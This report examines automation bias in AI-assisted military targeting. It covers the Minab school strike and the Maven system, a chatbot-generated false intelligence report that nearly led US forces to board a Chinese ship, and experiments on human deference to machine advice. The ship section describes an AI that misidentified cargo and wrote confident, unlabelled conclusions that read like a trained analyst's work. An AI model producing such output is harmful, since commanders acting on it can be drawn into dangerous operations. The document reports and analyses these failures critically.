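An army can plant bad data physically by setting out decoys, such as wooden or inflatable launchers, to draw fire. These add false alarms. It can also hide the real launchers under nets, which lowers the detection rate.

Suppose the enemy adds 100 decoys to the 10,000 vehicles, and each sensor mistakes a decoy for a launcher as often as it recognises a real one. Both sensors will now flag 81 launchers, 81 decoys and about 25 other vehicles. The share of correct alerts falls from 77% to 43%, even though the sensors work as well as before. Their errors are no longer independent, because the decoys are built to fool both.

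Another look with the same kind of camera may not help much in telling a real launcher from a decoy. Staff might learn more by watching what happens around the object for a day or two. A real launcher leaves tracks when it moves, its engine gives off heat, and its crew needs food and fuel. An enemy can fake some of these signs, but faking them for every decoy takes a lot of work. A supervisor who has three minutes to decide will have this evidence only if someone was already watching the site.

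Software can also become less accurate without anyone trying to deceive it. GZERO Media reports from Manson's research that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another. Airwars warns that the networks that recognise objects in drone video can struggle in some contexts and lighting. A model that learned to recognise launchers in a desert may have seen very few in snow. If a move to new ground cut the detection rate from 90% to 50% and doubled the false alarm rate to 10%, the original 10,000 vehicles would produce 50 correct alerts and 990 false ones. Fewer than 5% of the alerts would be right, but the confidence scores on the screen might not fall.

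The US Army is trying to prepare for such conditions with "aided target recognition", software that marks possible targets for a soldier to judge. Its C5ISR Center, which researches sensors and communications, has tested the software with an operational unit and adapted it for drones, according to ExecutiveGov. The Army trains the models on pictures from varied environments so that they can spot hidden or camouflaged targets, and it plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Its aims include reducing fatigue and making decisions faster and more accurate, according to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*.

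The Army also plans to build similar software into FALCONS, a new sensor for scouts. Thirteen soldiers gave feedback on early designs in February 2026, but it concerned matters such as ergonomics, button layout and screens, according to DVIDS's *Soldiers Engage with Advanced Battlefield Sensor Prototypes*.

None of these accounts gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and the Army doesn't appear to have published current ones. It may have good reason not to, since the rates could show an enemy which camouflage works. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the 90% and 5% in the example are too generous or too harsh. It's more important that supervisors have the rates, broken down by terrain and season, but it isn't clear that they do.

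### Who was under the roof?

Video after a strike may show a burning vehicle or a collapsed roof. It can confirm that the weapon hit the chosen point, but not that the choice was right, because the burning vehicle could be a decoy. A large second explosion suggests ammunition, although a fuel tank can also explode. If people were indoors, the roof that hid them before the strike may still cover them after it collapses.

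Even people on the ground can find it hard to establish who died in an attack. An American attack in Iraq on February 2, 2024 killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. His family needed two days to gather the remains, and a brother had to identify them. Reports describe the attack as an air strike, not specifically a drone strike, and Central Command told Airwars and The Independent that its internal investigation had found no indication that AI played any part in the targeting.

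Central Command's stated targets that night and the next day included command centres, rocket launchers and supply facilities, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. The strikes destroyed several buildings in the town of al-Qaim, wounded up to 15 people and allegedly killed between three and five medical workers from the Popular Mobilisation Forces, an Iraqi grouping of mostly Shia militias. An overhead camera could have recorded the destroyed buildings within minutes, but it couldn't have shown that one of the dead was a student or that others were medics.

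That information usually comes from relatives, hospitals and local witnesses. A command centre has little access to these sources in enemy territory, and its staff may have moved on to other targets by the time a family has identified a body. An investigator can add accounts from these sources later, but only if someone decides to look for them.

Mistakes at this stage can also hide earlier ones. If a headquarters struck all 585 vehicles in the example and its staff recorded every burning wreck as a launcher, the software would appear to have been right every time. Engineers who tested the software against those records would miss its errors, and retraining it on them would teach it that 495 ordinary vehicles were launchers.

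## How did wrong intelligence get through in the Iran war?

Two mistakes during the war with Iran show how false information can get through a command centre's checks. On February 28, 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. That spring, the US military also prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials found the error only after aircraft had taken off. Neither case was a drone strike, but staff planning one rely on similar databases and reports, so they could make the same mistakes.

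Most public information about the causes comes from anonymous officials. Bloomberg spoke to people involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry into Minab, and CNN's Lillis and Cohen spoke to people who knew about the ship. Other outlets have retold both stories many times, mostly from the same sources, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### How a school stayed on file as a naval base

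The missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times, which carried Bloomberg's investigation. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). An Associated Press story in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, cites Iranian state media's total of 168 and says there is no final count. Two American publications give higher totals, with over 170 in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) and at least 175 in Lawfare.

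The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that an IRGC naval installation was still operating less than 100 yards away. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a legitimate military target, and Just Security traces that label to when the site belonged to the base.

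The label may have been right at first, but the site changed. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall was built between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. The walls and separate entrances seem to have been complete by 2017, according to Bloomberg's findings in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, according to the Slovenian article *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* (roughly, "How the 'kill chain' chose a school as a military target").

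In 2019 some American intelligence analysts noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility seven years later. It is unclear how explicit their notes were. NDTV mentions only remarks about modifications, while a headline in The Decoder refers to a note saying that one target was a school. A note about a new wall should have led someone to check the site again, and one identifying the building as a school should have been enough to take it off the target list.

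The Decoder reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees two databases, MIDB and MARS, and that the transition between them is late. The agency didn't directly address the delay or the databases' flaws when Bloomberg asked, and pointed instead to its analysts' thorough work.

According to NDTV, the New York Times reported in June that the planners' satellite pictures were seven years old and didn't show the school. But pictures from 2019 should have shown the walls and football pitch, which were already visible in 2018. The planners' pictures may have been older than that or less detailed, or they may have shown the building without anyone recognising it as a school.

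### A thousand targets in a few days

The school was a planned target. Before the war, the military looked for sites whose destruction would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. IRGC naval sites were high on the list because the force can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which is close to Minab.

Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as reacting to an attack, especially when a country has chosen to start the operation. The school at Minab was a fixed site, and the deadline for assessing it came from the date American leaders had chosen for the assault.

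The New Indian Express reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (who prepare targets for attack), lawyers and commanders still reviewed the site, and that confidence in its military label stayed high throughout.

Extra reviewers help only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose five people each have a 50% chance of noticing that a building is a school. If they check it independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 3%, but if they all rely on the same wrong database entry, they will all miss it. The public accounts don't show how far each reviewer of the Minab strike looked beyond the database.

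No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the school before the strike. A specialist might have looked at the site differently, because their job is to ask who could get hurt. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for this work by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

Such a review wasn't compulsory, so a full team might have missed the site too. But the cut made a review much less likely. If the specialists had three 12-hour days to look at 1,000 targets, ten people could have spent about 21 minutes on each target, and one person about two minutes.

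### Did Maven recommend the school?

Officials told Bloomberg that the school came out of the Maven process as a recommended target. NDTV reports that the site was entered into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets and eventually "emerged" as one of those recommended for the first day. EconoTimes reports that Maven itself included the site among its recommendations.

Neither account suggests that Maven discovered the site, which the military had listed for years. Neither explains how much the recommendation depended on the software's ranking and how much on priorities people had set, such as attacking IRGC naval sites first. The Slovenian article notes that Bloomberg did not find that AI had chosen the school by itself and ordered the attack.

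Bloomberg's sources also said that some Central Command staff relied on Maven too much, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It remains unclear why they expected this. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms. Because Maven draws on more than 150 sources, users could easily assume that it checks them against each other.

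The analysts' notes were in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database, and it isn't clear whether the notes ever reached Maven. If they didn't, every record Maven held about the site may have listed it as an IRGC facility, leaving the software with no conflicting records to compare.

Maven might still have detected the playground in a recent satellite picture, but that would have been a lot to expect. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. On those figures, leaving the pictures to Maven meant a less accurate review, although the software has probably improved since then, and identifying objects is different from working out what people use a building for.

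The reported expectation would be an example of automation bias if staff skipped a check because they thought Maven had already done it. No public account identifies such a check. Bloomberg's sources know the inquiry from the inside, so their view that people relied on AI too heavily deserves some weight. But high confidence in the label also fits ordinary trust in an official database, and staff could have trusted paper files in the same way. According to the Ukrainian outlet Focus, one official involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that they had been confident in their intelligence and that Minab showed the danger of being too sure, a remark about the intelligence rather than the software.

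### An inquiry that nobody has published

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times. By March 11, a preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion and pointed to outdated targeting data, two sources confirmed in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that it still had to establish why planners had used old information and who had failed to verify it.

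President Trump at first blamed Iran. In June he said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July he told Fox News that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. That is hard to reconcile with officials' accounts that the inquiry was nearly complete for months before September.

In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had also delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On October 13 Jason Crow, a member of Congress, asked Hegseth for a publication date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after November's midterm elections. The Pentagon had not announced a date by October 23.

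### Humans, software or both?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. Many people had initially suspected AI, partly because of the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic over Claude. Lawfare also argues that whether AI was involved isn't the real problem. It cites an American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified its targets.

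The error began with people, who created the label and failed to update it. Maven may still have played a part in the strike, because the label could have gone uncorrected if staff expected the software to catch such mistakes. Without Maven, the planners would have had the same wrong label. They might also have prepared fewer targets or given an imagery analyst more time with each, but that is a guess.

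A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company isn't responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence the software had caused the mistake. The two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. This suggests that Palantir considers such a check feasible, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, because Palantir may never have promised one.

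The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from the attack on the base. Evidence from Amnesty International UK supports this conclusion by showing that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 structures in the IRGC compound next door. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but it didn't try to divide the blame between people and software.

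The mission also concluded that the US acted "wilfully", by which it meant recklessly, according to the passage quoted in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026). In the mission's view, American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead without proper verification. The mission did not find that they knew the building was a school. Its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than a criminal conviction requires, and its report isn't legally binding. The White House and State Department rejected the report.

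*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that, according to the mission, the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, planners may have been wrong about both the building and who was in it. The officials who described the Pentagon inquiry, however, attributed the error to the old label.

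On October 23, David Petraeus, a retired American general, told a conference that he believed a human had made the final decision. EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. He is very likely right, but his statement, like Admiral Cooper's about the whole campaign, doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the target.

### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

The false report about the ship began when an analyst at an American special operations command asked a chatbot to interpret intelligence about the ship's manifest, the official list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*.

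The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. People across the military read that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The United States was at war with Iran over its nuclear ambitions, so the report caused immediate alarm.

Four sources told CNN the military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air, according to BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*. Shortly before the operation, officials checked the intelligence behind the report, found the chatbot was wrong about the cargo, and called the operation off.

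One source said the report had "almost started a war". Boarding a Chinese ship by force could have caused a serious crisis, but whether China would have responded militarily is speculation. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the distinction hardly matters, because the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones with cosmetic changes.

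The analyst's role is uncertain too. The Pentagon hasn't commented, and TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has said whether the analyst knew about the mistake or what checks the report went through before it reached the operation's planners. The analyst may have trusted the chatbot completely, or may have checked some of its answer and missed the part about the cargo.

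Using AI a second time may have done as much damage as the original mistake, because the standard format made the chatbot's answer look like a trained analyst's work. There is no sign in the published accounts that the report labelled the chatbot's conclusions.

### What could the last supervisor have seen?

At Minab, a supervisor looking at the target in Maven would probably have seen a building labelled as an IRGC facility, close to actual IRGC facilities. The label wasn't surprising, and checking its source would have led back to the same outdated database. To find the error, the supervisor needed evidence from another source, such as a recent satellite picture, the school's website or Google Maps.

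That search wouldn't have taken long. At five minutes per target, checking 1,000 sites on public maps and in recent pictures would take about 83 hours, or roughly one working day for ten people. Public maps have mistakes and gaps, so finding no school on one doesn't prove that a building is military, but finding one is a very good reason to stop and look more closely.

In the ship case, the military already had the evidence. Someone who read only the finished report would have had little reason to doubt it, but going back to the original intelligence exposed the mistake. Checking the source would therefore have stopped the boarding, though at Minab the same check might have made a supervisor more confident in the wrong answer.

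Better provenance, the record of where information came from and how it was processed, could have helped in both cases. If the ship report had said that a chatbot identified the cargo, readers would have known what to check first. In the Minab case, the date when someone last confirmed each target's label could have shown which targets most needed another look, though it wouldn't have shown that the building was a school. If 100 of the 1,000 targets had labels more than ten years old, the same 83 hours would have allowed 50 minutes for each of those 100.

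The two claims also attracted different amounts of attention. The claim that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components was extraordinary, and boarding the ship was a single operation with obvious political risks. The claim that a building next to an IRGC base belonged to the IRGC was one routine entry among more than a thousand. Supervisors spend more time on claims that surprise them, so they are more likely to miss errors in routine ones.

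The operations differed in how much chance people had to stop them. A boarding party can turn back at the last minute. With two Tomahawks flying to programmed coordinates, probably nobody had a final look at the school. If an MQ-9 drone had carried out the strike, its crew might have noticed the football pitch or seen children outside. A one-way drone that nobody was watching would have given people no more chance to stop the strike than the missiles did.

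Nobody has published a count of the AI-written reports that were wrong and went unnoticed, so the ship case doesn't show that last-minute checks usually work. That case became news because the error was so serious and the check came so late. More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used the department's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months, according to TechRadar, although it isn't known whether the analyst in the ship case was one of them. Officials told CNN that the military and intelligence agencies have no single framework for verifying what such tools produce.

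The public accounts also don't explain why someone rechecked the intelligence about the ship. If a rule required it, the military had a safeguard that worked, though only just in time. But if an officer rechecked it only because of a doubt, another officer might not catch the next false report.

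## What do experiments show about automation bias?

People often follow bad machine advice when they are unsure of their own judgement, but the rate varies widely between experiments. In a simulation of drone strikes, volunteers changed their minds most of the time when a robot disagreed with them, even though its advice was random. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed an algorithm's wrong advice about 8% of the time when identifying aircraft. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software than when it came from human officers.

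### Acting on bad advice, and missing what the machine missed

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads to errors of commission and omission. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice. For example, a supervisor might approve a strike on a water tanker that software has labelled a launcher, even though the video shows a hose. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. For instance, a warehouse might have become a school, but the software gives no warning and nobody opens the recent satellite picture that shows the playground. Central Command's reported reliance on Maven to flag old intelligence could have led to errors of omission.

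In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events it didn't report. They also followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted the aid.

In both kinds of error, the person could have found the right answer. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes these errors from cases where software narrows the choices before the commander sees them.

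### Why do people defer?

One explanation for automation bias is that people save effort by accepting a recommendation with one click instead of taking the time to check it. Handing over work can be sensible. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the ideal, in which software handles the technical detail and people spend more time on questions such as whether an attack is legal. The danger is that people hand over the checking as well. Research reviewed in *Is That Clear?* (2026) supports the saved-effort explanation, because people over-relied on AI less often when checking its answer was more worthwhile.

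People also learn to trust a machine that is consistently right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. As software improves, people may therefore become less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

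A busy supervisor may also watch the video less closely because the software is already monitoring it. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people were especially likely to skip independent checks when they had a lot to think about, which is a further reason to worry about the caseloads described earlier.

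Finally, a supervisor may feel less responsible for a target that a machine proposed. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. It seems plausible that failing to veto a strike would likewise feel less blameworthy than ordering one, but the research wasn't about targeting.

### When is it reasonable to follow the machine?

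People show automation bias when they trust software more than its record justifies, or ignore contrary evidence they could easily have used. Following advice that turns out to be wrong isn't always bias. If software identifies launchers correctly 95% of the time and a supervisor looking at the same picture manages 80%, the supervisor should usually follow the software, even though some of the strikes will still be mistakes.

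Over-reliance can also result from an organisation's rules. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers' decisions, not with the operator's psychology.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, or give more weight to, evidence that supports what one already believes. The person in Andrew Moore's example suspected the house before asking the AI for supporting evidence, so the mistake began with the person. An analyst who had no opinion about the house and accepted the software's label would be showing automation bias. The two can combine, as when a doubtful suspicion becomes a firm belief because a machine's output seems to support it. Experimenters can separate them by asking people for their own answer before showing the machine's advice, since confirmation bias alone would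 not explain why someone abandons that answer to follow the machine.

### Fewer mistakes overall, but more of the machine's

To measure automation bias, researchers need to know how often people are wrong without advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice. Suppose supervisors judge 1,000 possible targets, and the software is right about 950 of them. Without advice, the supervisors misjudge 20% of the targets. With advice, they misjudge 2% of those the software gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong.

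| | Errors without advice | Errors with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 950 targets the software gets right | 190 | 19 |
| 50 targets the software gets wrong | 10 | 30 |
| All 1,000 targets | 200 | 49 |

Overall accuracy rises from 80% to about 95%, so a headquarters that tracked only the total would see an improvement. But when the software is wrong, the supervisors err in 60% of cases, compared with the 20% they would have got wrong alone. This increase is the measure of automation bias.

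The example also shows that such supervisors may add little. They make 49 errors, compared with the 50 they would have made by accepting every recommendation. They overrule the software 39 times, correctly 20 times and wrongly 19 times.

A total error count also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. Thirty errors could be thirty launchers that escaped or thirty bombed buses, so a good test would count wrongful strikes separately from missed targets. To measure errors of omission, it would also need to compare people whose software shows no alert with people who have no software and know they must look for themselves.

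### A robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that resemble drone strikes more closely than most. In the first, 135 students each sent a simulated drone to 12 places. At each place, they saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four pictures were marked with a tick for enemies, and the other four with a wavy line for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which symbol it had.

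The students gave an answer and rated their confidence. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot warned them that it could make mistakes. In fact it couldn't analyse the pictures at all, and it disagreed half the time regardless of who was right. The students got no feedback on their accuracy or the robot's. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths.

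The students reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their initial answers had been right 72.1% of the time, but in these cases their accuracy fell to 53.8%. They almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed, so their accuracy over the whole task would have been roughly 63%.

The second experiment, with 423 Americans online, gave a stronger result. Participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

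The robot's appearance hardly mattered. The students deferred about as much to a projection as to a life-sized robot in the room. Online participants reversed their answers in 67.9% of cases with the humanoid and 65.1% with a plain device that gave its opinion in a text box. This makes the findings more relevant to command centres, whose software looks much more like the text box.

Whether people deferred depended more on what they thought of the robot and of themselves. In the first experiment, those who deferred had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who did not. People who thought the robot was more intelligent were also more likely to defer. The online volunteers rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9.

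Given those beliefs, deferring to the robot made some sense. The volunteers' mistake was to assume, without evidence, that it was good at the task. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people trust an unfamiliar machine more than they have reason to. They are weaker evidence that people ignore what they can see, because the volunteers had only an uncertain memory of a picture shown for less than a second.

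Somewhat reassuringly, people were less likely to change an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", so the robot's disagreement was more likely to stop a strike than to cause one. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might also be less likely to follow bad advice to do harm than bad advice to hold back.

### Ten aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested far more people on an easier judgement. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by comparing its wings and tail with a guide.

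After five practice rounds with feedback, each person identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then got advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds where they got advice. After AI advice, those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got them all wrong. People also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

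The best-known result is that people with a moderate "AI background" were the most likely to switch after AI advice. This score combines how much people know about AI, how often they hear about it and whether they have used it. The estimated chance of switching was 25% for people with a moderate score, compared with 20% for those with the lowest score and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident.

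Switching isn't always a mistake, because it includes correcting a wrong answer after good advice. The top of the curve also rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, and guessing would give 2.5, so many participants may have had little reason to prefer their own answer.

Switching rose by about three or four percentage points in harder rounds, but in those rounds the time limit was shorter and more of the aircraft was hidden. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the increase came from time pressure.

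### Do soldiers defer less?

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. For this comparison, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against the guide.

In rounds with AI advice, cadets followed it and switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, and members of the public did so 9.0% of the time. The advice was correct in about half of those rounds, so these figures understate how often wrong advice misled people. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets' estimate is based on only 20 mistakes, and its plausible range is 4.4% to 12.1%.

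The cadets also sensibly distinguished between advisers, changing their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was supposedly well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference.

The study can't establish that West Point's training, which includes AI, explains the cadets' advantage over the public. The public sample came from nine countries in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many more people. The cadets all attended one American academy, were mostly men, and took the survey three years later. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right, against 52% for the public. In the statistical model, neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who followed wrong advice, so some other difference between the two groups probably explains the gap.

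General trust in AI doesn't explain it either. The cadets scored slightly higher than the public on the trust scale, 0.61 against 0.59, yet made fewer than half as many errors. Research summarised in *Is That Clear?* also found that a task can change how much people rely on AI without changing how much they say they trust it. Surveys of officers' attitudes are therefore a poor substitute for watching officers judge good and bad recommendations. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports one such survey, conducted at the US Army and Naval War Colleges.

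The largest of these military studies, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and asked participants to make strike decisions with it. They found strong evidence that participants were averse to the algorithm, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

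Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when an intelligence officer rather than the system supplied the information. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, which Shereshevsky thinks legal and ethical scholars too often assume without testing.

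This study deserves more weight than the studies of students, because its participants and software were much closer to those in real operations. But a lower approval rate for software doesn't show that people can spot its mistakes. If soldiers approved 70% of human recommendations and 60% of the software's, regardless of whether they were right, they would be averse to the software and still approve 60% of its mistakes. Similarly, when more detail leads soldiers to approve the software's targets as often as an officer's, their judgement has improved only if the extra approvals are of good targets. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

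*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, also found scepticism. Participants often questioned whether a machine could understand morality, and no one with a robot adviser described following it blindly. But people rarely describe themselves that way, and they may doubt a machine more readily on moral questions than on whether a shape is a truck.

### Rejecting good advice

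Ignoring a machine that is right, known as algorithm aversion, can kill people too. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. This was an air-defence error, but someone supervising drone strikes could make the same mistake by dismissing a correct warning that civilians are near a target.

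False alarms are a common cause, according to *Trusting the Tool*. In the earlier example of software searching for launchers, only 15% of the alerts were right. A supervisor who has dismissed the last ten alerts may dismiss the eleventh without looking. An army that buys warning software for civilians would face the same problem if the alarm sounded too often.

Figures for how often soldiers reject good advice are less reliable than figures for how often they follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion" in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's. But if about half of the cadets' 516 rounds contained correct advice, the 229 cases of aversion would mean that cadets rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten. More likely, the count includes many rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The study therefore doesn't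 show that cadets reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

Knowledge of AI seems to help some people use good advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, among people who had done badly during practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that were correct rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. This matters more than their switching less often, because a supervisor can become less gullible simply by ignoring the AI.

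### When the adviser is a chatbot

Almost all the military experiments above used short recommendations, such as "enemy" or "friendly". A language model can add a paragraph of fluent reasons, which makes its answer seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*. The model also writes about ship cargoes and missile launchers in the same confident tone, so readers can't tell from the style which answer is weaker.

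Research cited in *Is That Clear?* found that explanations can make people more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This is another reason to provide source links. The paper also cites a study of office-type work in which people given fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but had learned the least.

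It is harder to tell why someone accepted a chatbot's answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports on people who had 15 minutes to complete complex tasks with a language model. Some quickly accepted plausible answers with little checking. They may have trusted the model too much, but they may also have been managing their time or not trying very hard. The analyst behind the false report about the Chinese ship could have had any of these reasons.

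### From volunteers to targeting crews

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Their volunteers couldn't call for another drone, ask a colleague or look again at the picture with its symbol. A supervisor who can do these things should defer less to the AI. The experiments may still be a fair guide to how supervisors act when they have three minutes and a single blurred image, since that is much the same position the volunteers were in.

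Other differences suggest the experiments could underestimate deference in a real headquarters. The advice in the aircraft tests was wrong about half the time. Targeting software should be right much more often, and in Lyell and Coiera's review people made more automation bias errors with systems that were consistently accurate. The volunteers also judged only 10 or 12 cases, too few to form the habits of a long shift.

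In the robot and aircraft experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice. *Trusting the Tool* notes that this reduces over-reliance, so the experiments had a built-in safeguard. A supervisor in a command centre usually sees the recommendation first and may never form an independent view.

Real consequences could make supervisors more or less careful than participants in experiments. Someone who may kill a family has a strong reason to check the target again, which fits the Israeli participants' greater caution when the expected harm was high. But a supervisor also knows that a launcher left alone may kill friendly soldiers, and the commander may be waiting. Participants also know that researchers are studying their decisions, whereas on a busy night shift nobody may ask why a supervisor approved one target out of hundreds.

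Rank and experience may change the results too. Cadets aren't yet officers, and Kahn and colleagues recommend testing sergeants and officers in the middle of their careers. Long experience could help people recognise a bad recommendation, but years with software that was nearly always right could make them less likely to question one.

The largest gap concerns errors of omission. The cadet study couldn't test them, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. The robot and nine-country experiments also measured how people responded to advice. None of these results shows whether a targeting officer would notice a playground that the software hadn't marked.

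An army could test for automation bias in an ordinary exercise. It could give trained crews a full shift of mostly correct recommendations with a few known errors, including schools that the software doesn't flag. Comparable crews would judge the same sites without the software. The crews would need to believe that the shift was routine, since people who expect planted errors look harder for them.

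## Is there evidence of automation bias in Somalia and Gaza?

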